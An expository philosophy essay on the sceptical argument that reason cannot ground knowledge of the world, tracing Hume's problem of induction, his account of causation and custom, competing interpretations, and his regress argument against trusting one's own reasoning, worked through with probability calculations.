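# Whether human reasoning can be trusted: the argument that reason cannot ground knowledge of the world

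## What the argument claims and the ideas it relies on

The argument that reason cannot ground knowledge of the world belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is and when people have it. It is a sceptical argument, meaning that it denies people knowledge they ordinarily think they have. It starts from the premise that people observe only particular things, such as this loaf or that fire. Nearly all their beliefs about the world go beyond these observations. They sort things into kinds, expect tomorrow to go roughly as yesterday did, and believe that some events cause others. If observation cannot support these beliefs, something else must, and the obvious candidate is reason. The sceptic (anyone who makes such an argument, sincerely or not) then asks whether humans have the kind of reason this requires, and whether they could ever show that it works.

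Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. By observation people learn only about particular things, which they perceive now or remember perceiving.
2. A concept covers cases nobody has seen, so anyone who forms one has to choose which similarities matter.
3. General claims and causal claims go beyond everything anyone has observed.
4. So forming concepts, generalising and finding causes all take something besides observation, and reason is the candidate.
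5. Humans lack reason, or cannot show that the reason they have is trustworthy.
6. So humans have no knowledge of the world beyond what they are now observing or remember having observed.

### One loaf through the steps

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume used the example of bread, which serves for all six steps. Suppose a woman sees a loaf on a table. By looking and touching, she learns its colour, weight and consistency. She also remembers feeling fed after eating things that looked and felt like it. That is all observation gives her. Hume wrote that past experience directly informs people only about "those precise objects" they met, at the time they met them.

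Observation in this sense means what the senses and memory supply, without any conclusions drawn from it. "That will make a decent breakfast", for example, is a conclusion. The usual argument allows memory, but a harsher sceptic might not, since the belief that memories are mostly accurate is itself a general one.

Next, the woman thinks of these objects as bread. A concept is a mental category that applies to indefinitely many cases, and "bread" applies to loaves that no one has baked yet. To form it, she has to count some likenesses, such as the crust and the smell, and ignore others, such as having stood on the left side of a table. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that "most alike" has no fixed meaning until somebody has chosen which likenesses count. If he is right, she cannot avoid that choice by grouping together the things that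 are most alike.

His argument counts shared properties, treating every possible grouping of things as a property that its members share. A universe of three things, two loaves and a brick, has seven groupings: three with one member, three with two, and one with all three. The two loaves belong together in two of these, the pair of loaves and the group of everything. The first loaf and the brick also belong together in two, their own pair and the group of everything. In a universe of *n* things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ − 1 groupings. So on a bare count of shared properties, a loaf is as much like a brick as it is like another loaf.

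The loaves count as more alike only once someone decides that some properties matter more than others, and which properties matter depends on people's purposes. Goodman illustrates this with three glasses. The first holds water, the second holds hydrochloric acid, which is also colourless, and the third holds water with a drop of red dye. The two colourless glasses look alike, but a thirsty person needs to group the two glasses of water together.

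The woman comes to believe three things about bread: that the next loaf will nourish her, that bread in general nourishes people, and that bread causes the nourishment. She has observed none of this. She has not eaten the next loaf, and nobody has eaten all the bread there is. She remembers eating and then feeling better, but the sceptic will say that she never perceived one causing the other. Hume wrote that the senses inform us of the colour, weight and consistency of bread, but neither the senses nor reason can inform us of the qualities that make it fit to feed a human body.

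To draw a conclusion about a loaf she has not eaten from the loaves she has, she seems to need to assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Philosophers call this assumption the Uniformity Principle. She cannot have observed that it is true, because it is a claim about what she has not observed.

So she relied on something other than observation to get from a few remembered meals to a belief about bread. The candidate in step 4 is reason. If she did not use reason, or cannot show that reason makes such inferences reliably, the sceptic concludes that she does not know that the next loaf will nourish her, or that bread nourishes anyone. She knows only that there is something brown on the table and that she felt fed after some earlier brown things.

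### Deduction, induction and the a priori

The argument affects different forms of reasoning differently. In a valid deduction, the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. For example, if all bread nourishes and this is bread, then this nourishes. But the woman has not observed that all bread nourishes. Without that premise, she has only reports of loaves already eaten, and she cannot deduce from them that the next loaf will nourish.

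Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved cases or to general laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives its simplest form: all observed instances of A have been B, so the next instance of A will be B. An induction can have true premises and a false conclusion. Even if every loaf so far has been wholesome, the next one may be poisonous. Nearly all everyday expectations rest on induction, and so do the laws of the natural sciences, at least on the usual view of science.

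The distinction between a priori and empirical knowledge concerns how someone is justified in believing a claim, whereas deduction and induction are ways of getting from some claims to others. People know something a priori if they can know it without relying on observation, and empirically if they cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* illustrates the difference with pairs of examples. People can know a priori that green is a colour, but they need observation to know that grass is green. They can also know a priori that two plus two makes four, but the claim that two quarts of any liquid added to two quarts of any other make four quarts is empirical. It is also false, since water and carbon tetrachloride do not add up that way. A person needs some experience to acquire the concept of green, but that experience only enables her to understand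 the claim that green is a colour and is not her evidence for it.

The two distinctions cut across each other. The deduction about bread is valid, yet anyone who knows its premises knows them empirically.

There are two ways people might meet the sceptic's demand at step 4. They might know something about the world a priori, perhaps the Uniformity Principle itself, and add it to what they observe. Or they might be able to make a good argument from their observations to conclusions about unobserved cases, without relying on anything a priori. Hume's dilemma is the argument that both ways fail.

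### What causes a belief and what justifies it

Someone who asks why the woman expects the next loaf to nourish her may be asking about the cause of her expectation or its justification. The cause is how she came to expect it, which might involve years of breakfasts, her parents, or the workings of her nervous system. The justification is what makes it right for her to expect it. The same facts may answer both questions, but they need not. If a hypnotist gave someone a belief about bread, the belief would have a causal explanation but no justification.

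A belief can be true and based on a reliable sign but still lack justification. In *What Reasoning Might Be*, Markos Valaris describes a man called Tom who believes that certain spots on the face are a demon's mark and that whoever has them will soon die. Tom sees such spots on Bob and concludes that Bob will die soon. The spots are in fact a symptom of advanced disease, so Tom is right about Bob. Valaris holds that Tom's belief is still unjustified, because only his irrational theory leads him to take the spots as evidence.

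In everyday speech, "Where does that belief come from?" can be a question about how someone came to hold the belief or about what justifies it. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge, A Priori* points out that when the German philosopher Immanuel Kant wrote about the source of knowledge, he meant the source of its justification, not the source of the belief.

Step 4 is ambiguous in the same way. It might mean that no one could acquire the concept "bread", or the belief that bread nourishes, without some mental process besides observation. Or it might mean that no one could be justified in the belief without some ground besides observation. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. Since the argument's conclusion is about knowledge, and most philosophers think knowledge requires justification, the first reading, which is only about causes, is not enough to establish step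 6.

### Two senses of "reason"

In its strict sense, reason is the capacity to accept a conclusion because one grasps that other beliefs support it. In a passage Valaris quotes, the German logician Gottlob Frege defined inferring in this way, as making a judgement because we are "cognisant of other truths as providing a justification for it". The philosopher Paul Boghossian calls a similar requirement the Taking Condition. The version that Declan Smithies criticises in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* says that a person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that.

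This rules out cases where one thought merely sets off another. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, imagines a depressive who, whenever he thinks he is having fun, then thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The second thought depends on the content of the first, but the man has not inferred it, because he does not regard his fun as evidence of suffering.

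In its broad sense, reason is any mental process that sorts and extends what is observed in an orderly way, whether or not the thinker can state the grounds, and many animals have it. Boghossian discusses two examples from the philosopher Hilary Kornblith. A frog will snap up a pellet of birdshot rolled in front of it as if it were a fly, and will keep doing so with further pellets. A piping plover pretends to have a broken wing to draw predators away from its nest, but stops doing this for a particular animal once experience has shown that animal to be harmless. The plover, unlike the frog, uses the past as a guide to the present. Kornblith calls this reasoning, but Boghossian disagrees because he thinks that inference, in the sense that matters to epistemology, is something for which we can hold the thinker responsible.

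Most human thinking about things like bread falls somewhere between working out a proof and what the plover does. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes someone who wakes up, recalls that it rained in the night, concludes that the streets are wet and picks shoes accordingly. This takes a moment and hardly any attention, but Boghossian counts it as inference in the strict sense, and argues in the later paper that the person tacitly takes the rain to support the conclusion. Smithies thinks this asks too much of ordinary thinkers. A toddler who hears the front door and shouts "Dada!" presumably has no concept of one thing supporting another, yet Smithies thinks she knows by inference who has come home. If he is right, much knowledge comes from inference without the grasp of support that the strict sense requires.

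### Two versions of step 5

Step 5 contains an "or", and the two halves are very different claims.

On one version of the argument, reason in the strict sense plays no part in human habits of expectation. Hume's evidence was that infants and animals learn from experience too. A child who has burnt a hand on a candle keeps away from candles afterwards. Hume asks anyone who says an argument led the child to do this to produce it, and he rules out intricate arguments because an infant could not have had one in mind. In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he wrote that the mind in such cases is "not determin'd by reason" but by principles that link ideas in the imagination. His claim is only about the step from observed to unobserved cases, so it does not deny that people can do geometry. On this view, a woman expects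 a loaf to nourish her because bread always has, without ever taking the earlier loaves as evidence. It would be much harder to argue that people also lack reason in the broad sense, since even plovers seem to have it.

On the other version, the woman does weigh the evidence, but nothing has shown that her reasoning is reliable. She thinks of the hundreds of loaves she has eaten, takes them to support a conclusion about the next one, and believes it for that reason. The sceptic asks how she knows that weighing evidence in this way tends to lead to true beliefs. Any answer she gives will be more reasoning from the same mind, which is a little like checking a kitchen scale against itself. This version can also apply to more than beliefs about bread and causes, because a sceptic can ask the same question about her arithmetic.

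The first claim, that reason is absent, depends on how people actually think, so a psychologist could in principle help to settle it. The claim that reason is uncertified might be true even of someone who reasons flawlessly.

Each version also needs an extra premise to reach step 6. The version in which reason is absent needs the premise that only reason in the strict sense can entitle a person to a belief about the unobserved. The version in which reason is uncertified needs the premise that a person cannot know anything by using a capacity until she can show that it is trustworthy.

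### Which step each reply denies

- Kant denied step 1, at least as the sceptic understands it, because he held that experience already requires the concept of cause.
- Those who think that people can acquire concepts from observation without reason deny what step 4 implies about "bread" and every other concept.
- Those who think that people can observe one thing causing another deny the part of step 3 that concerns causes.
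- Philosophers who reject the demand for a justification of induction, such as Peter Strawson, deny that step 6 follows from step 5, since on their view people can be reasonable without first proving induction trustworthy.
- Those who try to prove that inductive conclusions are probable deny step 5, and offer the proof as the certificate the sceptic asked for.
- Hans Reichenbach and Gerhard Schurz, who defend induction as the best available method, grant that no one can show it to be reliable but deny that this leaves people without any justification for using it.
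- Those who allow reasoning to support itself deny step 5 too, because they think a person may properly use induction to show that induction is reliable.
- John Norton denies an assumption behind step 5, that inductions depend on some general rule which somebody would have to certify; on his view particular facts, about bread for instance, support them.
- Those who appeal to psychology and evolution deny step 5 on the strength of evidence that human reasoning is reliable, at least in the conditions it developed to deal with.

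## Hume's argument that reason does not carry us beyond what we have observed

Hume published his argument about induction three times, first in the *Treatise* (1739), then in a short anonymous pamphlet meant to attract readers to that book, and finally in "Sceptical Doubts", the fourth section of *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). In each version he argues first that people learn about causes only from experience, and then that they cannot reason from experience to anything they have not experienced unless they assume something that nobody can establish.

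### Why nobody can read an effect off its cause

Hume divides the claims people reason about into two classes. People can discover relations of ideas, such as the truths of geometry and arithmetic, just by thinking, whatever the world contains. Matters of fact are claims about what the world contains. A claim is a relation of ideas if denying it is a contradiction. It is a contradiction to deny that three times five is half of thirty, but not to say that the sun will not rise tomorrow.

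He then asks how people reach beliefs about matters of fact that they neither perceive nor remember, and answers that they always do so through cause and effect. A man believes that his friend is in France because he has had a letter from him. Someone who finds a watch on a desert island concludes that people have been there. In *Of probability; and of the idea of cause and effect*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume argues that even the belief that an object is the same one as before depends on causes. If the woman with the loaf leaves the kitchen and comes back, she has to suppose that nothing swapped the loaf for another while she could not see it in order to believe that it is the same one.

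So a good deal depends on how people learn what causes what. Hume claims they never learn it a priori. He imagines Adam on his first day, with perfect powers of reasoning and no experience. Adam could not work out from the look of water that it would drown him, or from the light and warmth of fire that it would burn him.

Billiard balls illustrate the argument most clearly. Suppose someone who has never seen one thing hit another has to say what will happen when a moving ball reaches a stationary one. However closely he inspects the moving ball, he will find only qualities such as its colour, shape and motion. The second ball's motion is a separate event, and he can conceive of the first ball's motion without it. Both balls might stop, or the first might bounce back. None of these outcomes is contradictory, so he cannot work out by thought alone which will happen.

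Hume thinks many people feel they could have predicted the collision without prior experience only because they have watched things bump into each other since infancy. He compares it with a less familiar case. Two smooth slabs of marble laid face to face are very hard to pull straight apart but easy to slide, and hardly anyone would guess this before trying it.

A physicist can calculate where the second ball will go, but Hume argues that she does so using laws of motion that people discovered by experience. Mathematics helps her apply these laws but could never have led her to them. Defining a cause by its effect does not remove the need for experience either. Food nourishes by definition, but whether the brown thing on the table is food is a matter of fact that she cannot settle by looking at it.

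In his anonymous pamphlet *An Abstract of a Book lately Published*, Hume lists three things he can find when one ball sets another moving: the balls touch, the first moves before the second, and the same thing happens whenever anyone repeats the trial with similar balls. He calls the third constant conjunction, and it is the only one that nobody can find in a single collision. People come to expect the second ball to move after seeing enough collisions, and without that experience they would expect nothing in particular.

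### The dilemma

The woman has gone from "bread like this has always nourished me" to "this bread will nourish me". Hume agrees that people always make this move. He wants to know what reasoning could take them from one claim to the other, and he argues that there is none:

1. Anyone who makes an induction relies on the Uniformity Principle.
2. Every argument is either a demonstration or an argument from experience.
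3. No demonstration can establish the Uniformity Principle.
4. No argument from experience can establish it without assuming it.
5. So no argument can establish it, and no reasoning leads from observed cases to unobserved ones.

In the *Treatise*, Hume states the Uniformity Principle as the claim that the course of nature always continues the same. Taken literally, this is stronger than anyone needs and probably false. Hume knows that experience is often mixed. In *Of the probability of causes*, a later section of the *Treatise*, someone who has found that nineteen out of twenty ships return expects nineteen of the twenty now leaving port to return. This person assumes only that the old proportion will hold for the new ships, not that all ships fare alike. But nobody has observed what will happen to the new ships, so even this weaker assumption raises the dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia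 of Philosophy notes that some philosophers do without the principle altogether. They ask directly for an argument from the loaves already eaten to the next one, and the same two difficulties arise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia takes step 3 to cover everything people can establish by a priori reasoning, and step 4 to cover everything for which they need experience, so the two cases leave no gap between them. This reading is needed because Hume's argument would be easy to evade if "demonstration" meant any valid deduction. "Whatever has always happened will go on happening, and nature has always been uniform, so it will go on being uniform" is a valid deduction, but nobody knows its first premise a priori.

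People might also know the principle without argument, by perceiving it or finding it self-evident. Millican, in *Hume's Sceptical Doubts concerning Induction*, points out that Hume overlooked this possibility in the *Treatise* but addressed it in the *Enquiry*. There Hume rules out perception because the qualities that make bread nourishing are hidden from the senses, and he adds that the step from past loaves to future ones is not self-evident.

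Step 3 rests on what people can conceive. Hume invites his readers to imagine something that falls from the clouds and looks just like snow but tastes of salt or feels like fire, or trees that flourish in December and wither in June. If a change in nature is conceivable, he says, it is possible, and nobody can demonstrate that something possible will not happen. The argument hardly needs the imagination, though, since a list of a hundred wholesome loaves followed by a poisonous one contains no contradiction. This matters because people may be bad judges of what they can conceive. Someone who doesn't know Euclid's proof, for example, may think he can conceive of a largest prime number.

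This shows that nobody can prove a priori that nature *must* stay the same, but it leaves open whether someone could prove a priori that it *probably* will. Millican regards this as a major gap, because Hume never considers whether mathematical reasoning about probability might support induction. Several philosophers have since tried to support induction this way, though Millican thinks the project highly questionable.

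Step 4 is the charge of circularity. Arguing from experience means inferring new cases from past conjunctions, which relies on the Uniformity Principle. So someone who argues that the principle will hold tomorrow because it has always held so far is using it to support itself. Hume calls this "taking that for granted, which is the very point in question". Philosophers dispute whether every argument of this kind is worthless, and one family of replies depends on the answer.

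In the *Treatise*, Hume also answers a common objection. The woman might say that bread nourished her because it has some power to nourish, and that this loaf, being bread, has the same power. Hume grants, for the sake of argument, that the earlier loaves had this power when she ate them. But nothing she perceives in the new loaf shows her what powers it has. If she answers that loaves that look like this have always had the power in her experience, she has made another induction, and he can ask his question again each time she gives that answer.

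Hume believed the question was new, but others had come close to it. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic who wrote around 200 CE, argued that anyone who infers a general claim from particular cases must review either some of them or all of them. If he reviews only some, a case he has left out may refute the claim, and if he tries to review them all, he will never finish. In India the materialist Cārvāka school accepted perception as a source of knowledge but rejected inference. According to the fourteenth-century philosopher Mādhava, they argued that nobody can infer fire from smoke without knowing that smoke always comes with fire. Nobody can perceive this for past and future cases, and anyone who tries to infer it needs another general connection of the same sort. This is quite close to Hume's dilemma. Hume added a division of arguments that he meant to be complete, and an account of what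 people do in place of reasoning.

### The idea of necessary connection

Someone who says that bread causes nourishment usually means that the bread makes nourishment happen, so that it must follow, and not just that it does follow. Hume calls this necessity "necessary connection." If people could perceive it, they could avoid the dilemma, because someone who saw that bread of this kind must nourish would not need to assume that the next loaf resembles the last.

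In *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*, the seventh section of the *Enquiry*, Hume asks where people get the idea of necessity. He assumes that every idea is a copy of some earlier impression, his word for a sensation or feeling at the time someone has it, so he looks for the impression that this idea copies. He does not find it in the billiard balls, since people see only one ball move and then the other, and he says that events seem "conjoined, but never connected".

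He then considers whether people feel this power in themselves, for example when they decide to raise an arm, and gives three reasons to think they do not. A man whose arm has just become paralysed may try to move it and feel the same command over it as before, so what he feels cannot be a power to move it. People learn by experience that they can move their fingers at will but not their livers, which they would have known in advance if they felt the power directly. And anatomists have found that a person moves her arm through muscles and nerves that she may never have heard of. If she does not know what her will acts on first, Hume argues, she can hardly be aware of the power by which it acts.

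Repetition is the remaining candidate, but it looks unpromising because the hundredth collision is just like the first, and earlier collisions have no effect on later ones. In the *Treatise* version, also titled *Of the idea of necessary connexion*, Hume concludes that repetition changes the observer. After enough collisions, she sees the first ball coming and her mind moves at once to the thought of the second ball rolling away. She feels this movement of thought, and that feeling is the impression Hume was looking for. Necessity, on this account, "exists in the mind, not in objects". People mistake it for something in the objects because they tend to attribute to things the feelings that regularly accompany them.

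Hume called his claim that causal necessity lies in the mind his most violent paradox, and he expected readers to protest that causes would go on operating if there were no minds at all. He agrees that regular sequences of events do not depend on anyone's thinking about them. He also grants that objects may have qualities entirely unknown to us, which people are welcome to call "powers". But he denies that anyone understands what it would mean for the necessity we feel to exist between two colliding billiard balls.

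The weak point is the assumption that all ideas are copies of impressions. Someone who thinks the mind can supply its own concepts will not be troubled when Hume fails to find the impression, and Kant's reply starts from this view. It is also odd that copying a feeling of expectation should produce the idea of one thing making another happen, rather than just the idea of expecting something. Hume would probably reply that this is his point, and that people have no better idea of necessity than this one.

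He ends with two definitions of "cause". In the *Enquiry* they come to this:

- A cause is an object that another object follows, where objects like the second follow all objects like the first.
- A cause is an object that another object follows, and whose appearance always leads the mind to think of that other.

In the *Treatise*, Hume also requires the cause to come before its effect and to be next to it in space and time. By the first definition, saying that a string's vibration causes a sound means that similar sounds have followed all similar vibrations. By the second, it means that when we notice the vibration we immediately expect the sound.

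Hume's two definitions of cause, one based on regularity and the other on a habit of thought, are not equivalent. A regularity that nobody has noticed satisfies the first but not the second, while someone who hastily connects black cats with bad luck has the habit of thought without the regularity. In the *Enquiry*, Hume confuses things further by restating the first definition as the claim that without the first object, the second would never have existed. That is a different claim, since bread can nourish a woman who might have been just as well fed on porridge.

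Hume's first definition of cause covers *all* similar objects, including future ones. So even if "bread causes nourishment" states only a regularity, nobody has observed that it is true, and anyone who believes it has already made an induction. Defining causation without necessity therefore does not help with the dilemma.

### Custom

If no argument leads people from past loaves to future ones, something else does. In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, the fifth section of the *Enquiry*, Hume calls it custom or habit, meaning any tendency to repeat something that comes from having done it before and not from reasoning. Someone who has often found flame and heat together sees a flame and thinks of heat. Because she sees the flame, the thought of heat is more vivid and steady than a daydream, and this vividness makes it a belief. Hume argues that belief cannot be an extra idea added to a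 thought, because people could then believe anything they liked, whereas in fact they can imagine a horse with a man's head but cannot make themselves believe in one.

Hume's main evidence for custom is that our expectations depend on repetition, which strengthens habits but would not change the result of reasoning. A person who studies one circle can draw the same conclusions as if she had studied every circle. By contrast, he says, nobody could conclude from a single collision that all bodies move when struck, but everybody expects it after a thousand similar collisions.

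I don't think this settles much, because it is true only of reasoning about ideas, as in geometry. Someone weighing evidence may have good reason to trust a thousand cases more than one, since a single case could easily be a coincidence.

 Her assumption that coincidences rarely run to a thousand cases is, of course, something Hume would then ask her to defend.

Adults often generalise from a single case, as when a chemist runs one careful experiment, and this is also a difficulty for Hume's appeal to habit. He replies that long experience has given them a more general habit of expecting whatever has followed from a thing once to follow from it again. He also says that when past cases conflict, as with the ships, people usually weigh them knowingly and do not just follow an impulse. So he accepts that adults consider evidence, but claims that they treat the past as a guide to the future out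 of habit, and that all their weighing assumes it is one.

Hume finds further support in animals. In *Of the reason of animals*, he describes a dog that can tell from his master's tone of voice that a beating is coming. If the master changes the signal, the dog soon changes his expectations. Nobody supposes that the dog has an argument for the Uniformity Principle, and Hume thinks that when people and animals do the same thing, the same explanation should apply to both. He even calls reason a "wonderful and unintelligible instinct". So he accepts that people have plenty of reason in the broad sense, and denies only that reason in the strict sense takes them beyond what they have observed.

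So the argument will not change how anybody behaves. Hume says that a man convinced that his understanding played no part in these inferences would go on making them, because he can no more help it than he can help feeling love or hatred in the right circumstances. The sceptic threatens the justification of the habit. Hume does offer some reassurance about its reliability. Expecting like effects from like causes is so necessary for survival, he thinks, that nature was wise to leave it to instinct, since reason is slow, absent in infants and prone to mistakes. But he knows this about instinct and reason only from experience, so a sceptic who has accepted the dilemma will not accept it as justifying the habit.

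### A verdict on justification or a thesis in psychology

Readers disagree about whether Hume meant that inductions are unjustified. The reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia shows where they differ. The dilemma, if it works, establishes that no chain of reasoning leads from an induction's premises to its conclusion. To conclude that the induction is unjustified, one needs the further premise that an inference without such a chain is unjustified.

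Don Garrett and David Owen deny that Hume relied on any such premise. According to the encyclopedia, they read him as advancing a "thesis in cognitive psychology". Garrett takes Hume's main point to be that no process of reasoning establishes the Uniformity Principle. Owen takes it to be that people do not reach their conclusions through a series of connecting ideas, as they would if they were using the faculty of reason.

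There is good textual evidence that Hume's argument concerns what causes our inferences about the unobserved, rather than whether they are justified. In the *Treatise*, he asks whether reason or the imagination produces the expectation, which is a question about causes. He also states the circularity in causal terms, saying that the same principle cannot be both the cause and the effect of another. In the *Enquiry*, he allows that a claim about future cases "may justly be inferred" from one about past cases, which would be a strange concession if he thought all such inferences unjustified.

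Peter Millican reads Hume as a real sceptic about the rational basis of induction. He takes Hume to be arguing against the English philosopher John Locke, who thought of reasoning as a kind of perception. According to Locke, someone following a demonstration sees a connection between ideas that is certain, and someone reasoning about what is likely sees one that is probable. If Hume is right, the woman sees no connection between the loaves she has eaten and the next one, not even a probable one.

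Hume also wrote in the *Treatise*, in *Of the probability of causes*, that even after observing a constant conjunction "we have no reason to draw any inference" about things beyond our experience. This is hard to read as a remark about mental mechanisms. So is his complaint in the *Enquiry* that an argument from experience takes for granted the point in question. That is a fault in an argument, but people often come to believe things through faulty arguments. If Hume had only wanted to know what causes people's expectations, he would have had to rule out that a bad argument for the Uniformity Principle had persuaded them, as well as showing that there is no good one.

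Hume does rule this out with the example of a child who has touched a candle, because an infant has no argument for the principle, good or bad. But he introduces the child only at the end of "Sceptical Doubts", after the dilemma. The most natural reading of the *Enquiry* is probably that he held both views and argued for them separately, using the dilemma to show that no argument supports induction and the child to show that no argument produces it.

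A third group of readers, including Tom Beauchamp and Alexander Rosenberg, hold that Hume was attacking only the rationalists of his time, who thought that some inductions were demonstrations. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this reading makes it hard to explain why he also attacked arguments from experience.

Millican reads Hume as a sceptic about induction, so he has to explain why Hume warmly recommended it throughout his work. In *Hume's 'Scepticism' about Induction*, Millican (2012) argues that the two are compatible unless one assumes that people should rely on a method only if they can give an independent rational justification for it. He thinks Hume regarded this assumption as a prejudice shared by Descartes and the most extreme sceptics. Hume's own policy was to trust our faculties unless investigation showed them to be defective. Hume asked what the extreme sceptic wanted people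 to do, since they would all die if they stopped drawing conclusions about food. He concluded that people who cannot say why they believe a stone will fall should be wary of theories about the origin of worlds.

So on either reading Hume does not reach step 6 of the sceptical argument. A sceptic can reach it from Hume's dilemma by adding the premise that an uncertified method gives no knowledge, and most replies to Hume address that stronger argument. But Hume's policy of initial trust faces a difficulty, because in the *Treatise* he also argued that people who investigate their own reasoning carefully enough will find that it undermines itself.

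## The argument that checking our own reasoning leaves no grounds for belief

Hume's dilemma concerns only the step from observed cases to unobserved ones, so it doesn't apply to arithmetic. But the *Treatise* also contains an argument against all reasoning. We all know that we sometimes reason badly, so we ought to take our own reliability into account. Hume argued that if we do this as thoroughly as reason requires, we will end up with no beliefs at all.

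### Older doubts about reason

The worry that people can test reason only with reason is much older than Hume. Sextus called whatever people use to tell truth from falsehood a criterion, and compared it to a measuring instrument. In *Against the Logicians*, he says it would be a shame to work hard to find good rulers and balances but neglect the standard inside us that we use to test them.

It is hard to see how anyone could test that inner standard. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, Sextus describes three ways an attempt to prove a disputed claim can fail. Each proof may need another, without end; the argument may rely on the claim it is meant to prove; or it may rest on an assumption whose opposite an opponent can equally assume. Sextus responded by suspending judgement, concluding only that the case against a criterion is as strong as the case for one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's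 *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) notes that modern sceptics question whether people can have knowledge, whereas his school questioned whether it is rational to have beliefs. Hume's argument about reason also threatens belief.

In *Deliverance from Error*, an account of his intellectual life from around 1100, the Persian theologian al-Ghazālī describes a search for knowledge that nothing could make him doubt. He knew that ten is more than three. If a man denied it and turned a stick into a snake to prove his point, al-Ghazālī would wonder how he did it but would not doubt the arithmetic. His senses did not meet this standard. A shadow looks still, but an hour later it has moved. A star looks the size of a coin, but geometry shows that it is bigger than the earth.

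Al-Ghazali had found that reason sometimes overruled his senses, and he asked whether some judge beyond reason might overrule reason in the same way. No such judge had appeared, but that did not show that there was none, since dreamers are also sure of things until they wake up. He could not argue his way out of this doubt, because any proof would have to start from the simple truths he was doubting. He remained a sceptic for nearly two months until, he says, God cured him with a light rather than a proof.

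The comparison with the senses is imperfect, because he learned that the shadow moves partly by looking at it again, so he used his senses to help correct their mistake. He also had no evidence for a higher judge, only the thought that there might be one. Hume's argument doesn't need one, because it starts from mistakes that people know they make.

### Hume's regress

Hume makes the argument in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of the *Treatise* that begins with mathematics. The rules of mathematics are infallible, but people misapply them. So how far someone should trust her answer to a sum depends on how often she has got such sums right. She should treat her reason as "a kind of cause, of which truth is the natural effect", though other causes often interfere.

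Hume thinks mathematicians and merchants already behave this way. A mathematician who has just found a proof is not completely sure of it. He grows more confident each time he goes over it, more confident still when his friends approve, and most confident when the learned world accepts it. Merchants rely on their bookkeeper's skill, but they also lay out their accounts in a way that gives them extra security.

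Hume argues that if long sums are only probable, short ones are too. Anyone can shorten a long sum one number at a time until only two numbers remain, without ever finding the point at which probability turns into certainty. This argument is less convincing, because failing to find a boundary does not show that there isn't one. Millican (2018) points out in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* that people may grasp some truths at once, without calculating, and that the same risk of error does not obviously arise there.

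Even if Hume is right that all knowledge "degenerates into probability", we have so far lost only certainty. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of a sum still has excellent grounds for believing it.

The argument threatens all belief once Hume applies the same reasoning to probabilities. Suppose a clerk adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 and gets 500,500. She then considers how reliable she is at long sums, and becomes a little less sure. But she may have misjudged her reliability, so she has to consider how good she is at judging it, and then how good she is at judging that. Hume says that each of these judgements, even a favourable one, weakens her original belief because it is itself only probable. The judgements never end, and he holds that nothing finite can survive an infinite number of reductions, so the result is "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

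### What the numbers show

Hume gives no figures. The simplest way to supply some is to multiply by 0.9 at each check, which gives 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on. The probability is about 0.35 after ten checks and below 0.01 after forty-four. Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020) report that several well-known philosophers have taken Hume to be multiplying probabilities like this. The title of their paper, *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, is the philosopher David Stove's verdict on Hume's argument.

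The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid objected to Hume in 1785 that endless reductions need not add up to a total loss. If the clerk's confidence falls by 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.025, and so on, it never falls by more than 0.2 altogether. Peijnenburg and Atkinson think the objection misses Hume's argument, because it requires the later checks to come ever closer to perfection. Hume could reasonably reply that people are worse at judging their own judgement than they are at adding.

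A bigger problem is that if the probability that the total is 500,500 falls to zero, the clerk should be certain that the total is something else, and she cannot have learned that by doubting her own arithmetic. Millican suggests that Hume was using a different scale, on which someone with *p* cases in favour of a claim and *n* against should believe it to degree (*p* − *n*)/(*p* + *n*). If nineteen ships out of twenty have returned, this gives 18/20, or 0.9. If the cases are evenly balanced, it gives 0, so zero on this scale means having no opinion either way, which is 0.5 on the usual scale.

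The clerk's confidence would fall to that point if a single bad check anywhere in the series wiped out all her evidence. Peijnenburg and Atkinson argue that the correct calculation is different. She has to consider how likely her total is if the check is sound, and also how likely it is if the check is unsound, since a clerk who is wrong about her reliability may still have added correctly. Suppose that the total is 0.9 likely to be right if the check is sound and 0.5 likely if it is not. If she trusts the check completely, her confidence is 0.9. If she then treats the check itself as only 0.9 likely to be sound, it becomes

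0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.86.

If she doubts the check on her check in the same way, the check is only 0.86 likely to be sound, and her confidence becomes

0.9 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.844.

Each fall is 0.4 times the one before. The sequence approaches the value that another round of doubt would leave unchanged. This value solves *x* = 0.9*x* + 0.5(1 − *x*), so it is 5/6, or about 0.833.

The table compares the three ways of calculating, with each check 0.9 likely to be sound if the one above it is.

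| What an unsound check does | 1 check | 2 checks | 3 checks | 10 checks | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes the total wrong | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.349 | 0 |
| Wipes out all evidence for the total | 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.865 | 0.674 | 0.5 |
| Makes the judgement just below it 0.5 likely | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.844 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

So whether belief survives depends on how far the effects of a mistake spread. Millican compares the middle row to a message passed down a line of people, where one person's mistake can ruin the message and a long enough line makes it worthless. Hume may have had this picture in mind, because he refers ahead to the regress when he discusses chains of historical testimony earlier in the *Treatise*. But the clerk's checks don't work this way, because her total is just as likely to be right even if she is bad at estimating how well she estimates her error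 rate.

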